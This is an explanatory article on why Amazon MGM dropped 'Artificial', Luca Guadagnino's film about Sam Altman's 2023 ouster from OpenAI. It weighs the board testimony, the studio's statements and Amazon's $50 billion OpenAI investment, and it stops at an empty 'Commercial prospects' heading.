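# Why Amazon MGM dropped "Artificial", Luca Guadagnino's film about Sam Altman and OpenAI

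## What is "Artificial", and what events does it dramatise?

"Artificial" is a comedy-drama by the Italian director Luca Guadagnino about Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. It covers a few days in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and then took him back. Amazon MGM Studios paid for the film and planned to release it. The studio dropped the film in June 2026, four months after Amazon announced an investment of up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Neon, an independent American distributor, bought it on 30 June. It premiered in New York on 5 October 2026 and opens in US cinemas on Christmas Day.

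### The company and the people

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI more capable than people, would benefit all humanity. In 2019 it restructured so it could raise capital, but the nonprofit's board kept control of the whole enterprise. A majority of directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had no board seat.

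Six people sat on the board in November 2023. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked at the company. The other three were outsiders who held no shares in it: Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. The film's five best-known characters are these:

| Person | Position in November 2023 | Actor |
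|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Co-founder, chief executive, director | Andrew Garfield |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder, chief scientist, director | Yura Borisov |
| Mira Murati | Chief technology officer | Monica Barbaro |
| Greg Brockman | Co-founder, president, chairman of the board | Cooper Hoffman |
| Elon Musk | Co-founder; left in 2018 | Ike Barinholtz |

Jason Schwartzman and Mark Rylance also appear, according to *New 'Artificial' trailer* (Heath, 2026). Musk's part in the story is the earlier struggle over who would run OpenAI, not the firing. Altman later described that struggle in court. By his account, the other founders once asked Musk what would happen to his control of OpenAI if he died, and Musk answered that perhaps it should pass to his children.

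### 17 to 22 November 2023

Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed the dismissal papers on Thursday 16 November. Field (2026) recounts in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that the document, later a court exhibit, ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. Altman learned of his dismissal on a video call around noon on Friday, minutes before it took effect.

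In the announcement posted by OpenAI (2023), the board gave one reason for removing Altman: he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its work. It gave no example. The board also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to remain an employee. He resigned within hours. In a note that Fortune (2023) reprinted, he told staff, "Based on today's news, I quit". Three senior researchers left with him.

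Microsoft had no warning. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that he could not get a clear explanation from the directors either, and called the affair "amateur city", Courthouse News reported.

Over the weekend, investors and OpenAI's own executives pressed the board to reverse its decision. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* contains his sworn account of one of these meetings. The executives argued that OpenAI would collapse without Altman and that this would betray its mission. Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever also described a call about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, and putting Anthropic's leaders in charge. He opposed the idea, but remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive". The talks ended almost immediately because Anthropic raised practical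 obstacles.

Altman and Brockman came to the office on Sunday 19 November to negotiate, with Nadella mediating. The directors held firm and that night replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning. Altman asked whether things were moving in a good or a bad direction, and the trial made Murati's reply famous: "Directionally very bad. Sam this is very bad." She told him that the directors would not care if everyone quit.

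On Monday, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new research group there, and Nadella offered to hire every OpenAI employee who wanted to follow. More than 750 people, nearly the whole company, signed a letter threatening to do so. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever also signed, opposing a decision he had approved four days earlier. Microsoft's offer made the threat credible because the employees could move together, leaving the directors with almost no staff. Nadella also called publicly for changes in how OpenAI was governed, saying "Surprises are bad" (quoted in Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*).

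The two sides reached a deal on Tuesday 21 November, and news outlets around the world reported it on Wednesday. DW's *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (2023) listed the new directors: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce; Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only member of the old board to stay. The formal handover came a week later, when Altman and Taylor announced further changes in messages to staff, published in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*. Murati would return to her old post, Microsoft would get a non-voting observer on the board, and the new directors would commission an independent review. Altman did not regain a board seat until March 2024.

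### What the directors had against Altman

The old board never published its case for firing Altman in full. Much of the documentary evidence came out because Musk sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024, accusing them of abandoning the nonprofit's purpose. The suit went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, and lawyers for both sides questioned the people involved about the events of November 2023.

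In his deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but had thought it impossible while most directors were obviously friendly with Altman. That changed after several directors left the board. After he talked with the three outside directors, they asked him for supporting screenshots, and he wrote them a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying, undermining his execs, and pitting his execs against one another". When Musk's lawyer asked what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever said "Termination". He had sent the memo using a form of disappearing email because he feared leaks, and had kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to make the discussions disappear. He also wrote a second memo, which criticised Brockman.

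OpenAI's lawyer then went through the evidence behind the first memo, and it looked weaker. Most or all of the screenshots had come from Murati. Sutskever had included a claim that Altman had lost an earlier job, at the start-up investor Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, and he never checked it with that executive. He had also accused Altman of misleading Murati about whether a new model needed an internal safety review, but admitted at the deposition that he had no first-hand knowledge of Altman's position. He had not spoken to several of the people the memo named as witnesses. "It didn't occur to me", he said. He said the whole process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

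That weakens the memo as proof of particular lies, but it weakens the general complaint less, because the directors had other sources. Toner testified that Murati's conversations with the board had weighed heavily in the decision. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports video testimony in which Toner said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Murati's grievances also predated the crisis. In a September 2022 document, apparently shared with Altman, she complained that constant panic and changes of priority were producing "chaos and churn", and asked him to bring his concerns to her directly.

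Murati's position is the hardest of the five to interpret. She testified that Altman told one person one thing and the next person the opposite, and that he had undermined her in her job. Yet she had wanted him to stay because, Bensinger and Babu (2026) reported, OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Toner was unforgiving, saying that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Both accounts can be true. Murati could have thought Altman a bad manager and still have judged, once the staff were ready to leave, that the company would not survive without him. Sutskever gave much the same explanation for changing sides.

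The firing can also be read as a fight over board seats. In October 2023 Toner published a paper that Altman took as criticism of OpenAI's safety practices and praise of Anthropic's, and he tried to remove her from the board, according to press reports summarised in Gizmodo's *Amazon MGM Studios Backs Out of Sam Altman Biopic*. Sutskever testified that he too had at one point supported removing her. The quarrel may well have hastened the decision to fire Altman, but it cannot have been the origin if Sutskever's doubts went back a year and Murati's to 2022.

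For the independent review, the law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and went through more than 30,000 documents. In the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old board had described its reasons accurately, and that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. This is evidence against press reports from 2023 that linked the firing to an alarming research breakthrough. WilmerHale also faulted the board for acting without a full inquiry and without hearing from Altman, and concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The findings deserve some caution because OpenAI released only a summary, and the two directors who oversaw the review, Taylor and Summers, had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence.

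Several colleagues testified under oath that Altman misled people. On the witness stand, he denied being dishonest, and no court has found that he misled anyone. The jury rejected Musk's claims after about two hours because he had sued too late, and it did not rule on their merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury's role was advisory, and the judge agreed with it and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026).

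### From script to finished film

The screenplay is by Simon Rich, a humorist who once wrote for the television show "Saturday Night Live". Rich is also a producer, along with Guadagnino, Jennifer Fox, Jeffrey Clifford and David Heyman, who produced the Harry Potter films. When the project became public in early June 2025, the studio had not formally approved it, Guadagnino was still negotiating, and Garfield, Barbaro and Borisov were only the likely leads. Morris (2025), in *Amazon’s MGM is reportedly making a film about Sam Altman*, already foresaw trouble over a conflict of interest, because Amazon had a large investment in OpenAI's rival Anthropic. The obvious suspicion that summer was that Amazon would be too hard on OpenAI.

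Amazon MGM had released Guadagnino's tennis drama "Challengers" in 2024 and was about to release his campus drama "After the Hunt", with Julia Roberts, in October 2025. Shooting on "Artificial" began in Dolores Park in San Francisco on 30 July 2025, only eight weeks after the first reports of the film, then continued in Turin and ended in October. The budget was $40 million. Damon Albarn, the singer of Blur, composed the score. By June 2026 the film was in the last stages of post-production.

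Guadagnino finished shooting about half a year before the Musk trial opened, so the courtroom testimony of Murati, Toner and Altman came too late for Rich's script. But much of the story had already been published by then. The Wall Street Journal ran a long account of the firing in March 2025, and lawyers asked Sutskever about it at his deposition. He confirmed that he had waited for a favourable board, as the article reported. He disputed its claim that he had expected the staff to cheer, saying he had expected them not to feel strongly either way.

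### Who pays for a film, and who releases it

A film has to be financed and then distributed. Distribution means booking cinemas or streaming the film, and paying for trailers, posters and advertising. A large studio often does both. It approves a budget, owns the film and releases it through its own distribution arm. Amazon MGM had this arrangement with "Artificial" and held the worldwide rights.

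Before release, a studio usually holds test screenings, where a recruited audience watches an unfinished cut and fills in questionnaires. The studio uses the scores to guide editing and to help decide how many cinemas to book and how much to spend on advertising, which can cost nearly as much as the film. Cinemas keep roughly half of ticket sales, so a studio that spent $40 million on a film and $30 million promoting it would need about $140 million in ticket sales to break even, before any income from streaming or television.

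A distributor such as Neon more often comes in once a film is finished or nearly finished. It watches the film, offers a price for the rights in some or all countries, and then pays for the release. If it declines, it is said to "pass", and it seldom gives a public reason. The buyer's calculation differs from the studio's because the production money is already spent and the price need not cover it. A studio that no longer wants its own film can release it anyway, shelve it, or sell it to recover part of the budget and save the whole cost of marketing.

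## What did Amazon MGM do in June 2026, and what did it say?

Amazon MGM chose to sell "Artificial". In the third week of June 2026 the studio told Guadagnino that it would not release the film, and his agents began showing it to other distributors. Puck, a subscription news site, first reported the decision late on Thursday 18 June, and Amazon confirmed it without giving a reason. Most of what is known about how the studio decided comes from unnamed people, whose accounts conflict.

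### The release plan

When Amazon gave up the film, it was planning to release it in early 2027. Gizmodo, relaying Puck, wrote that the studio had initially meant to release it later in 2026, and The Daily Beast gave both dates as possible. The reports differ because the plan had changed in the spring. On 4 May Ruimy (2026), in *Luca Guadagnino’s ‘Artificial’ Delayed to 2027*, relayed a report from Page Six Hollywood, an offshoot of the New York Post's gossip column. According to its sources, Amazon MGM was moving the film from the autumn to early 2027 to avoid "The Social Reckoning", Aaron Sorkin's sequel to "The Social Network", which was due in October. Both new films were about ruthless technology billionaires, and Garfield had co-starred in "The Social Network", the 2010 drama about the founding of Facebook.

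The trade site TheWrap reported that the later plan included a possible premiere in spring 2027 at South by Southwest, a festival in Austin, Texas. World of Reel, Jordan Ruimy's film blog, presented the premiere as already settled, but TheWrap's wording is safer because the festival was nine months away.

The Daily Beast described "Artificial" as an expected contender for the awards presented in early 2027, which are for films released in 2026. A release early in 2027 would have made the film wait about a year for the next awards. Ruimy (2026), in *Luca Guadagnino’s ‘Artificial’ Dropped by Amazon/MGM in Surprise Studio Exit*, recalled that the postponement had already struck many people as odd, because they had expected the film at the autumn festivals. Avoiding Sorkin's film is a good enough reason for a delay, and a studio does not usually discuss a festival premiere for a film it has decided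 to discard. But Amazon MGM dropped the film about six weeks later, so it may also have been losing enthusiasm by May.

### How the film tested

Guadagnino had been preparing "Sgt. Rock", a comic-book film with Colin Farrell. When DC Studios scrapped it, he looked for something he could make quickly and took on "Artificial". Less than a year after he started shooting, the studio could show the whole film to ordinary audiences.

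The New York Times reported that Amazon MGM had test-screened the film in four markets, according to the Seattle technology news site GeekWire. Ruimy (2026), in *A24, Netflix, Warner Bros. and Focus Pass on Luca Guadagnino’s ‘Artificial’*, also reported screenings in four cities and said one of them was in April. The cut ran just under two and a half hours.

Accounts of the audiences' reactions differ. Variety, the Hollywood trade paper, reported that the screenings had gone well. TMZ's *Luca Guadagnino's Sam Altman Movie Dropped After Amazon Partners with OpenAI* and The Next Web's *Amazon has dropped its nearly finished Sam Altman film* repeated Variety's report, so they add no independent support. Variety also quoted an insider who thought Altman and Musk were the characters audiences would "like the least". This isn't evidence of a bad reception, because people often enjoy films about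 characters they dislike.

Ruimy was much less favourable. He called the test screenings "a total letdown", but the details he gave a few lines later are more useful than that verdict, and they describe mixed reactions. He wrote that viewers praised the acting and the score, and singled out Schwartzman and Hoffman in supporting parts. They disagreed about Garfield, whose performance some found more and more exaggerated as the film went on.

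The two accounts may concern different screenings or different cuts. Amazon MGM has the questionnaires but has not published the scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether the results were bad enough to deter a studio. But the screenings show that people at Amazon MGM knew by April what kind of film they had, two months before the studio dropped it.

### The week of 15 June

Guadagnino reportedly heard the news on Tuesday 16 June, according to The A.V. Club's *Amazon abruptly drops Luca Guadagnino's movie about new "strategic partner" Sam Altman*. The film trade publication Screen Daily, citing other reports, wrote that Mike Hopkins, the head of Prime Video and Amazon MGM Studios, had made the decision and told the director himself. The Playlist's *‘Artificial’*, which relied on Puck, added that Hopkins had also told the producers.

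According to Ruimy, other studios saw the film on Wednesday and Thursday at screenings that the sellers tried to keep secret. Late Thursday night, Matt Belloni of Puck published the story, and Variety, Deadline and The New York Times followed.

Reports differ on when Amazon confirmed it, but Friday 19 June is the best-supported date. Hot 92.9's *Luca Guadagnino's 'Artificial' will no longer be released by Amazon MGM Studios*, a report from ABC Audio, says the studio confirmed the news to ABC Audio on Friday. TheWrap's *Amazon MGM Drops Luca Guadagnino’s Nearly Completed Sam Altman Movie* and the New Zealand site rova also date the statement to Friday. The Next Web put both the confirmation and the stories in Variety and Deadline on Thursday, which may also be right, because late Thursday night in Los Angeles is already Friday in New York. Ruimy at one point dated the statement to Wednesday,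 which is almost certainly wrong, since that would be a day before the story that prompted it.

Belloni's article also gave the first explanation of the decision, in a passage that the technology writer Siegler quoted in *Amazon Meddles*. A source "familiar with Amazon’s rationale" had told Belloni that the finished film was markedly darker than Rich's script, and darker than the project Guadagnino had pitched and developed. Belloni then wrote that Hopkins had watched a cut and decided to "pull the plug". GeekWire's summary said that Hopkins found the film darker than the script Amazon had bought. Belloni attributed that judgement to the unnamed source, although GeekWire's version is the natural way to read the passage.

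The Next Web, drawing on other outlets' reports, wrote that Amazon had seen all the early versions of the script before Guadagnino joined. This is compatible with the account of Belloni's source, who described a change between the script and the finished film. The test screenings are harder to reconcile with that account, because they gave the studio a chance to notice any problem with the tone by April at the latest, and in May it was still reported to be planning a release. Hopkins may not have watched the film until later, since an executive in charge of both a streaming service and a studio does not see every film at every stage.

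Siegler suspected that Amazon wanted the public to see this as Hopkins's decision. That is reasonable, because sources who know a company's rationale often speak with its approval, and Amazon would rather people think a studio head disliked a film than that its cloud business had a say. But Hopkins was also the obvious person to make such a decision, and he could have made it either because he disliked the film or because of the cloud business.

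### What "dropped" meant

Amazon gave up releasing "Artificial" but said it was helping the filmmakers find another distributor. CAA Media Finance, part of the talent agency that represents Guadagnino, handled the search. Some coverage made the decision sound more final than it was. TMZ wrote that Amazon was "scrapping" the film, and The Next Web described a decision to "shelve" it.

If Ruimy has the days right, this search began before Puck's story appeared, so Amazon did not offer the film to others merely to quiet the criticism. The first screening for buyers came a day after Guadagnino reportedly learned of the decision, so either the agents moved very fast or some people involved had known earlier.

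Siegler granted that Amazon had not interfered with the making of the film, but said that abandoning the release was arguably worse. If no other company had wanted "Artificial", dropping it would have silenced Guadagnino. That risk lasted until Neon bought the film. Amazon had a financial reason to want a buyer, since a sale would recover part of the budget.

### The statement

An unnamed Amazon spokesperson gave the same two-sentence statement to several outlets, including TMZ, Variety and Deadline. The spokesperson expressed respect and admiration for Guadagnino and the hope of working with him again, then said Amazon believed that "Artificial" "will be better served if it were released by a different studio" and was working closely with the filmmakers to find one.

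The spokesperson did not explain why another studio would serve the film better. The statement does not mention Hopkins, Altman or OpenAI, or discuss the film's tone, quality, test scores or commercial prospects. On the day of the confirmation, Cheng and Loving (2026) wrote in *Amazon MGM Dumps a Sam Altman Biopic* that the company had given no reason and that Hollywood was bound to be suspicious.

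Siegler read the phrase "better served" as a version of "it's not you, it's us". Taken literally, the words do suggest that the problem was Amazon and not the film, since moving to another company would help a film that embarrassed its owner but not one that was simply bad. But this reading relies heavily on a polite phrase, and Amazon may have been vague because it was trying to sell the film that week. Announcing that audiences or its own studio head disliked "Artificial" would have lowered the price.

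### The denial

Amazon's position became a little more definite on Sunday 21 June, when TheWrap reported that the studio denied that the film's subject matter and tone had anything to do with the decision. TheWrap paraphrased the denial without quoting a spokesperson, so its exact wording is uncertain.

As reported, the denial covers both subject and tone. The part about tone contradicts Belloni's source, who had given the darker tone as Amazon's reason only three days earlier. Both accounts apparently came from people who spoke for Amazon or knew its thinking. The studio may have made a narrower statement, for instance that it had no objection to an unflattering portrait of Altman, which TheWrap then shortened. Or the company may have realised that "too dark" sounded much like "too hard on Altman" and backed away from that explanation.

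The denial, as TheWrap reported it, did not mention Amazon's investment in OpenAI. The Next Web had already noted that the company would not say whether the financial relationship had influenced the decision. The denial still covers the investment by implication. The investment could have given Amazon a reason to drop "Artificial" only because the film is about OpenAI and its chief executive, so if the subject played no part, neither did the investment. Amazon could have said outright that OpenAI had nothing to do with the decision, but companies often avoid repeating an accusation even when it is false, so the omission does not show that the investment played a part.

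If neither subject nor tone was the reason, the studio either did not think the film good enough or did not expect it to make money. A third account, published two days later, gave a reason of this kind. Ruimy (2026), in *Luca Guadagnino’s ‘Artificial’ Drew Mixed Reactions Following Secret Buyer Screenings*, cited a Page Six Hollywood report whose sources called Amazon's decision a "question of taste" and dismissed talk of a "grand conspiracy". They said some people had simply not liked the film. This account fits the denial better than Belloni's does, though not perfectly, because disliking a film for being too dark is also a matter of taste. It also came from unnamed sources, and Amazon did not publicly endorse it.

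### The filmmakers' response

The New York Times reported that the decision "shocked the filmmakers". Siegler attributed the word "shocked" to at least one of Times reporter Nicole Sperling's sources. Guadagnino himself made no public comment for the first week.

The filmmakers' shock is understandable, since the film was almost finished and Guadagnino had a long history with the company. TheWrap counted "Artificial" as his third film with Amazon MGM. The Playlist also included "Suspiria" (2018) and "Bones and All" (2022), which came out before the studio took its present name. The A.V. Club saw a tension between the filmmakers' shock and Amazon's claim to be working closely with them. Both could be true if the cooperation began after the filmmakers learned that Amazon was dropping the film. By then, Guadagnino's own agents were running the sale.

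Guadagnino first spoke publicly about the matter on Friday 26 June, in an interview on Italian television. The interview was widely reported, including in the Argentine newspaper La Nación (Trzenko, 2026, *El director Luca Guadagnino rompió el silencio y habló de Artificial*). TheWrap's *Neon Plots Awards Push for Luca Guadagnino’s Sam Altman Movie ‘Artificial’* gave an English version made with Google Translate, so the wording is approximate. Guadagnino said he could not say much "because we are right in the middle of this situation". He then turned from Amazon to the film's theme, a "small oligarchy" that exercises "truly radical control" and is changing the identity of the United States and the whole world.

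The Express Tribune's *Luca Guadagnino says AI is 'changing the identity of the world'* (2026) presented Guadagnino's remark as being about the technology, which he considered one of the defining issues of the age. In TheWrap's translation, he is complaining about the few people who control the tools. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, would fit that description as well as Altman does, but in the translated remarks Guadagnino named neither man and did not accuse the studio of anything. He had good reason to be careful, because the film still had no distributor.

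## Did Amazon's investment in OpenAI cause the decision?

The investment probably contributed to the decision, but no document or named witness has shown that it did. Amazon had strong reasons to stay on good terms with Altman, most of which arose after it approved the film. But it kept working on "Artificial" for nearly four months after announcing the investment, and then helped sell the film to a company that would release it. It is harder to judge whether Amazon would have released the film itself if it hadn't invested. That depends partly on how much Mike Hopkins, the head of the studio, disliked the cut he watched.

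### The agreements between Amazon and OpenAI

The two companies announced a partnership on 27 February 2026, and OpenAI (2026) wrote that Amazon would invest $50 billion. According to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a notice to the US securities regulator, the first $15 billion was due on 31 March. Amazon could buy the other $35 billion of shares at any time, and had to buy them if OpenAI reached specified milestones or listed its shares in the United States. The obligation would lapse if neither happened by the end of 2028.

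The public copy of the contract leaves out the milestones. GeekWire mentioned speculation that they involved achieving AGI, but Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was not making new deals that stop when AGI arrives. The $35 billion also depended on a separate collaboration agreement, which the companies kept private. If that agreement ended, so would Amazon's commitment to invest.

Amazon's $50 billion was the largest part of a $110 billion funding round. The Japanese investment group SoftBank and the leading AI chipmaker, Nvidia, put in $30 billion each. The round valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money.

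OpenAI also pays Amazon. In November 2025 it signed a $38 billion contract for computing from AWS, Chain Store Age reported, and the February agreement added $100 billion over eight years. OpenAI promised to use about 2 gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. Two large nuclear power plants produce about that much electricity.

AWS also became the only outside cloud distributor of OpenAI's Frontier, a platform on which businesses build and manage teams of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. The software itself runs on Microsoft's machines. OpenAI would also adapt its models for Amazon's consumer products. Amazon was now OpenAI's investor, supplier, distributor and customer. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in an interview quoted by Amazon that OpenAI would be one of the "very big winners" in AI and that the investment would yield a good return over a long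 period.

Amazon has since paid the full $50 billion. Its first-quarter accounts, quoted in Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026), record the first $15 billion. According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, Amazon invested another $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the last $21.3 billion after 30 June. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon did not explain why it had paid.

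Amazon agreed to invest the full $50 billion in OpenAI, for a stake of about 5%, although OpenAI had met neither of the conditions that would have forced Amazon to pay. A likely reason, which 张 attributes to the Financial Times in *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, is that OpenAI renegotiated its cloud contract with Microsoft in April 2026. Microsoft had considered legal action over OpenAI's partnership with Amazon, and Amazon agreed to the full investment only after the renegotiation. When the studio dropped "Artificial" in June, Amazon had invested between $15 billion and $28.7 billion and had at least $21.3 billion still to invest.

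### Amazon's stake in Anthropic

Amazon also owns part of Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. It invested about $8 billion in the company from 2023 onwards, and in April 2026 it valued that stake at roughly $74 billion, according to Fortune (2026). That figure assumed that Anthropic was worth $380 billion, but by June investors valued the company at $965 billion. Amazon invested another $10 billion in the second quarter, according to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock*, and has pledged up to $33 billion in all. Amazon reported that Anthropic, like OpenAI, has also made a multi-year commitment to use several gigawatts of Trainium capacity.

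A film that harmed only OpenAI might have helped Anthropic, in which Amazon had more at stake, so the first reports of the project in 2025 raised the opposite concern, that Amazon stood to gain from the film. A film that turned audiences against the whole AI industry would have helped neither investment. The Anthropic stake makes it less likely that Amazon dropped "Artificial" out of fear for its AI investments as a whole, but no less likely that it worried about offending Altman, whose company had become a large customer.

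### What the difference in scale shows

"Artificial" cost $40 million, which is 0.08% of $50 billion. The investment would have paid for 1,250 films of the same size.

The comparison explains why Amazon might readily give up the film if it threatened the partnership. Suppose executives thought the film had a 1% chance of reducing the value of a $50 billion investment by 8%. The expected loss would be $40 million, as much as the film's entire budget. They could have dropped the film without thinking the danger likely or expecting the film to do badly. In *Why Amazon Ditched Its Prestige Sam Altman Biopic*, an article for the left-wing magazine The Nation, Schwartz (2026) argued that even a summer blockbuster could never be worth as much to Amazon as its investment in OpenAI.

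That is true, but the film could not have cost Amazon all $50 billion. Nobody has published an estimate of how much of the investment's value the film put at risk, which is the relevant figure. Amazon had also paid only part of the money by June. The film's budget was still only 0.27% of the $15 billion that Amazon had certainly invested by then.

The bigger problem is that the ratio would be the same whatever Amazon's reason was. A company worth about $2.8 trillion can also afford to give up a $40 million film because its studio head dislikes it. And if a large enough difference in scale always led Amazon to drop a film, Amazon MGM could hardly release one critical of any major AWS customer. The figures establish that Amazon had an incentive, but proving motive would require evidence that the decision-makers acted on it, such as an email or testimony from someone who was present.

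### Protecting the relationship with OpenAI

If the partnership changed Amazon's mind, the studio should have treated the film differently once the partnership began. It did, though not straight away.

| Date | Amazon and OpenAI | "Artificial" |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | No announced partnership | Filming begins |
| October to November 2025 | OpenAI signs the $38 billion cloud contract | Filming ends |
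| February 2026 | Amazon announces the $50 billion investment | Post-production continues |
| April 2026 | OpenAI renegotiates its contract with Microsoft | Test audiences have seen the film |
| May 2026 | Amazon is free to invest the rest | The studio reportedly plans a release in early 2027 |
| June 2026 | At least $21.3 billion remains to be paid | Amazon drops the film and Neon buys it |
| July 2026 | Amazon completes the investment | |

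The order of events partly supports the critics. When Amazon MGM approved the film, Microsoft still had the right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, which it gave up only in October 2025. The people who approved "Artificial" therefore did not yet have to consider OpenAI as a partner, although Amazon's leaders may have hoped for a deal, because Amazon and OpenAI had signed a confidentiality agreement in May 2023.

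The months after February are harder to explain. An executive who feared offending Altman could have stopped the film in March and saved the cost of finishing and testing it. Instead, the studio was still reported to be planning a release in May. Hopkins may not have watched the film until later, or the partnership may have been insecure until Microsoft's objections were resolved. Amazon was increasing its commitment to OpenAI in the same few months that it gave up the film, so the timing is more suspicious than a count from February suggests, but timing alone doesn't show that the investment caused the decision.

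OpenAI also had limited power to punish Amazon. The contract let Amazon buy the remaining shares whenever it chose, so Altman could not refuse its money over a film. OpenAI had also committed to spending $100 billion on AWS over eight years. If offended, OpenAI might have cooperated grudgingly or taken later business elsewhere. Either would have hurt Amazon, but much less than the headline figures suggest.

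In TheWrap, Cheng and Loving emphasised OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public, possibly before the end of 2026. They argued that both OpenAI and Amazon needed to avoid bad publicity so close to the offering. But former colleagues had accused Altman of dishonesty in their testimony that spring, at a trial that news outlets covered closely, and Amazon still invested at least another $21.3 billion. A film can reach people who ignore court reports, but professional investors follow them, so "Artificial" was unlikely to tell investors much that was new.

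Amazon's efforts to sell "Artificial" suggest that it wasn't trying to suppress the film. The studio could easily have afforded to keep it unreleased, but instead helped the filmmakers look for a buyer. The film will now open in the US on 25 December 2026, earlier than under Amazon's last plan.

Amazon may only have wanted someone else to release the film. It would then not have to advertise an attack on Altman, send its executives to the premiere or campaign for awards for the actor who played him. Selling the film would also damage its relations with Guadagnino less than shelving it. This motive fits the evidence much better than a wish to suppress the film.

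Cheng and Loving quoted a leading Hollywood agent who called it "undoubtable" that the investment had influenced the decision. The agent had read the script and presumably knows how studios work, but Cheng and Loving did not suggest that the agent had inside knowledge of this decision.

### Altman, Bezos and Altman's denial

Some coverage discussed a personal connection between Altman and Jeff Bezos. The Next Web called their relationship a friendship, while The Washington Times (2026) said only that they knew each other. Altman attended Bezos's wedding to Lauren Sánchez in Venice in June 2025, but that doesn't establish that the two men are friends.

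Several reports also gave Bezos the wrong job. The Washington Times and The Decoder's *Amazon drops its OpenAI drama film* both called him Amazon's chief executive, but he is its executive chair. Both relied on Variety, and Hiru News, a Sri Lankan outlet, published a version of Variety's report with the same error. Jassy runs the company. He appeared with Altman on television to present the partnership and said the two of them had been talking "for a while". It therefore makes more sense to start looking for pressure from above with Jassy, although no report says that he intervened.

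The wedding took place before filming began, so if Altman's acquaintance with Bezos could protect him from an unflattering film, Amazon would probably not have spent $40 million on one. The Blaze, a conservative news site, noted that no public evidence linked the relationship to the decision.

On 5 October 2026, the day of the premiere, Welch (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Insists He Did Not Interfere With ‘Artificial’ Release* that Altman said he had nothing to do with Amazon's decision and "never spoke to Jeff Bezos about it". Altman would have had reason to say this whether or not it was true, but his remark about Bezos is specific enough that Bezos, or anyone who had known of such a conversation, could contradict it. In June, an OpenAI spokesman had not responded to TheWrap's request for comment.

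Altman's denial is evidence against the simplest accusation, that he asked Amazon to get rid of the film. It does not rule out self-censorship, in which a company holds back a work to avoid displeasing someone powerful who has not asked it to. Hopkins could have known without being told that Amazon had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and that Jassy had praised the company on television. He could have decided on his own that the film would embarrass his superiors. In that case, Altman's denial would be true, and so would a statement from Jassy that he had given no instructions.

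Self-censorship is plausible because employees often anticipate what their superiors want. It is also very hard to disprove, because it involves no request and often leaves no written record. The same is true of an ordinary decision to drop a film for artistic reasons, so the lack of evidence that anyone applied pressure cannot show which happened.

### A film darker than its script

Amazon had reportedly seen all the early drafts of the script, which is the main evidence against the explanation Belloni's source gave, that the finished film was much darker than the studio had expected. Press accounts in 2025 had already described the script as unflattering. Belloni, who had read it, called it an indictment of the recklessness with which companies were commercialising AI, and said it portrayed Altman as "a liar and a master schemer", in a passage quoted by Schwartz.

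Moon (2026) argued in *Amazon won't release Sam Altman biopic focused on OpenAI's 2023 leadership crisis* that Amazon knew from the scripts what sort of film it was approving and rushing into production. Schwartz asked whether the studio's leaders had neglected to watch the dailies, the footage sent for review after each day's shooting.

Given these objections, Amazon can't have been surprised that the film portrays Altman as dishonest, but the tone could still have surprised the studio. Rich is a comedy writer, and a liar who schemes against his colleagues can be very funny on the page. Guadagnino could have made the same scenes bleak through the acting, music or editing. Amazon might have wanted a comedy about ridiculous people and received a drama about frightening ones. The reports that Amazon saw the script also cover only the drafts written before Guadagnino joined, so the script may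 have changed later.

The insider's remark that audiences would like Altman and Musk least does not help settle the question, because a viewer could say the same of a satire that followed the script exactly.

A studio that finds a film too dark usually asks for changes first. Amazon had at least six months before the planned release, enough time to re-edit the film, but it has not said that it asked for a lighter version. Perhaps it did and Guadagnino refused. Some well-known directors have contracts that give them the final say over the edit, which leaves the studio few choices besides releasing the film as it is or dropping it.

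Amazon could also have dropped the film because of both its tone and the investment. In *Amazon's decision to dump Sam Altman movie Artificial absolutely stinks*, Ma blamed the investment but allowed that the tone might have been part of the reason. Hopkins may have disliked the bleak portrait of Altman and also worried that it would offend a business partner, without separating the two reactions even in his own mind. If he did think the film too dark, nobody outside Amazon can say whether he would have accepted an equally dark film about someone the company did no business with.

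### Commercial prospects

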